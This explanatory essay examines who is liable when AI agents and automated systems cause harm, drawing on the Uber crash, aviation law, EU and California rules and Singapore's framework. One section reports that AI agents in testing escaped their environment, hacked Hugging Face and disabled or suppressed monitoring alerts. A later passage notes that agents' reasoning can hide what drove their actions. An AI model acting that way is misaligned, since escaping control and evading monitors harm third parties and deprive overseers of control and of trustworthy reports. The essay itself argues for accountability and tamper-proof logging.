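The safety driver was looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

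The legal consequences were much less evenly shared. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

The case fits Elish's account of who gets blamed, at least in the criminal courts, but it fits less well with the idea that the human had little control. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in just under three seconds at that speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

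The driver therefore deserved some of the blame, but Uber had more influence over the risk. It had put one person alone in a car that almost never needed intervention, which reliably makes people inattentive, and it didn't use the means it had to notice the inattention. A more conscientious driver would have made that car safer for a while, but restoring the second crew member or the factory braking could have made every car in the fleet safer.

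### How aviation divides responsibility

Aviation law reduces the problem by assigning each party's duties before anything goes wrong. Under US regulations, the company that holds an aircraft's design approval must report certain serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. The aircraft's owner or operating organisation is primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy. The pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and has final authority over it.

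Current US rules for small drones make the remote pilot responsible for the operation. That makes sense for someone flying one drone within sight, but less for someone watching 20 on a map. The proposed Part 108 would move that responsibility to the company. This fits how the work is done, since the company chooses the software, the number of drones and the length of the shift.

The shift doesn't remove the crumple zone entirely. A company can write a procedure that nobody could follow while supervising 20 drones, then dismiss the coordinator who breaks it. Investigators would need to ask whether it was possible to follow the procedure, as well as whether the coordinator did.

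### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

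Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This offers some protection against the moral crumple zone, because a company that gave an overseer no time or no power to intervene would itself be in breach. The Act's fines apply to companies, not to the overseers they appoint.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those for AI built into products covered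 by certain EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028.

The article also covers fewer systems than its wording might suggest. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high risk, while one that edits a shop's website normally wouldn't. AI in certified aircraft and drones falls under aviation law, and the AI Act only requires the European Commission to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

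### Paying for harm under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with who pays for harm. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

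An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that the software learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale.

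Proving a defect inside an AI system could be very difficult, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

A supervisor's carelessness doesn't release the maker from liability either. If a defective drone injures a child after a supervisor approved the delivery without looking, the supervisor's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the child. But a person whose own fault contributed to their loss might receive less or nothing, such as someone who approves an agent's command without reading it and loses their family photographs.

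The directive leaves out many of the losses that agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, the company has to rely on its contract or on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against the business that used an agent also depend largely on each country's law.

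### California's bar on blaming the AI

California has a narrower law. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no sign that anyone had used this defence in California. Supporters pointed instead to a Canadian case. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that didn't exist, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, ruling that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

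TechNet, an industry group, warned that the bill risked making companies liable for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. A person who sues for negligence must still show that the company had a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm.

The final law is weaker than the committee's analysis implies. The analysis, written in May 2025, quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The enacted text doesn't let a company use "the agent did it" as a defense, but it expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's share of the fault.

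That second argument is the core of the responsibility gap in legal form, and the law leaves courts to judge it on the evidence. This seems right, because an absolute ban would make companies pay for accidents that no precaution could have prevented. Such a policy is defensible, but it amounts to strict liability.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is non-binding guidance. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users behave responsibly.

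The framework is more specific about accountability than most. It recommends dividing duties among the managers who approve an agent's purpose, the team that builds it, the security staff and the people who use it, and agreeing similar divisions with outside suppliers. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the company should then be able to find out quickly whose agent it was.

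A named owner can become a new crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they could not prevent. For example, a company might make one manager the owner of 200 agents without giving that manager the power to turn them off. Investigators could use the register to find out whom to ask, but the manager's name there would be little evidence of who is to blame. The framework also advises companies to check regularly whether human oversight is working. An honest check would expose this sort of arrangement.

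### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in early August, telling it to keep all records of the incident. Alabama later opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

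California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes four main allegations:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable".
- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and by its own account learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
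- It misled customers and the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring.
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

California's complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

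*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

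The point about other labs could help or hurt OpenAI. If every lab has the same problem, it is harder to show that OpenAI was unusually careless. But a company could foresee a problem that the whole industry has identified. This point would be more persuasive as a defense if OpenAI could show that its precautions were as good as its competitors'.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties could reach 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. They would be far larger if it counted every customer who read a misleading promise. For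 a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders may matter more than the penalties.

The suit is mostly about blame and explanation. Penalties would go to public funds, so Hugging Face would probably have to seek compensation for its losses separately. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Recorders and incident reports

The dispute over the 80 incidents shows how much accountability depends on evidence, and aviation has spent decades making sure that evidence is recorded. An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as height, speed and the position of the controls. A second recorder stores the crew's conversation, and both have cases built to survive a crash.

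Recorded data can show that an honest witness was mistaken. At Nogales, it showed that the console was working when the pilot believed it had frozen. In Tempe, investigators used sensor logs to reconstruct the software's changing classifications to a tenth of a second, and a camera recorded where the driver was looking.

Aviation also collects reports of events that did little or no harm. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots and other aviation staff to report specified safety events within 72 hours. It protects people who report honest mistakes, but not gross negligence or wilful wrongdoing. In the United States, the remote pilot of a small drone must report an accident to the FAA within ten days if it causes a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone.

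People report more when their reports can't easily hurt them. US law therefore keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, though lawyers can use the factual records behind them. AI companies have no comparable protection for the research they publish. Boone notes that California's complaint uses OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company whose disclosures are used against it in court may publish less, which is a good reason to require reporting and to protect some of what companies report.

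California's SB 53 already requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. But Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the July intrusion. Its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. An aviation regulator with a rule that narrow would not receive reports of most near misses.

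### What an agent's log should contain

An AI agent's action log is its equivalent of a flight recorder. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the full record "decision–action lineage". It traces an action from the source data, through the agent's inferences, recommendation and decision, to the effect, and includes an entry for each handoff between agents.

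For an agent that has sent a wrong payment, a useful log would include:

- who set the goal, in what words, and who owned the agent;
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its permissions at the time;
- each tool call, with its inputs, its result and the time;
- each approval, with the name of the person or automated reviewer and the text they saw.

People often forget to log the prompt that the approver saw. If the prompt read "update supplier details" but the command changed a bank account number, a log of the command alone would make the approver look careless, when in fact the software had misled them.

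The agent must not be able to alter its log. OpenAI's disclosure about disabled monitoring makes this a practical concern. The surrounding software should write each entry to a separate system that the agent can't reach, preferably before the action runs, so that the record survives if the action causes a crash or deletes data.

### What logs cannot show

Even a complete and unaltered log leaves several important questions open:

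| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved at 14:03:07" | Somebody using the supervisor's account allowed the action | Whether they read or understood it |
| The agent's explanation | The model produced this text | Whether the reasons in it led to the action |
| No alert | The monitoring software raised nothing | Whether all was well or the monitoring failed |
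| Model version and inputs | What the model received | Whether it would do the same again |

Timing can help with the first row. Approval half a second after a long command appears is good evidence that nobody read it, but a 30-second delay is only weak evidence that somebody did, since they may have been doing something else.

An AI agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions along with hints to the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An investigator should therefore treat an agent's reasoning like a witness statement and check it against what the agent did.

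Investigators can sometimes test an explanation by rerunning the same software. This works for a conventional autopilot, but less well for a language model, whose responses can vary. If an investigator repeats a situation 100 times and the agent makes the harmful payment in four, the investigator can estimate a failure rate of roughly 4 per cent but still won't know why the agent made the original payment. The company may also have retired the model by then, so it needs to preserve the model along with the log.

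Determining whether a reasonable supervisor would have prevented the harm requires evidence about people, such as how often comparable supervisors catch a planted fault. A log of the machine's actions can't replace that evidence, and without it, hindsight makes the warning look obvious. An investigator who already knows that command 412 deleted the database will find it in seconds, but the supervisor had to read 411 harmless commands first.

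The log may not include the most important decisions, because people made them months earlier. The Tempe car recorded where the driver was looking and the software's errors, but investigators had to look elsewhere to learn that Uber had removed the second crew member and seldom checked on the one who remained. A company that deploys agents should therefore keep a dated record of who decided how many agents each person supervises and which actions need approval, and what evidence they had at the time.
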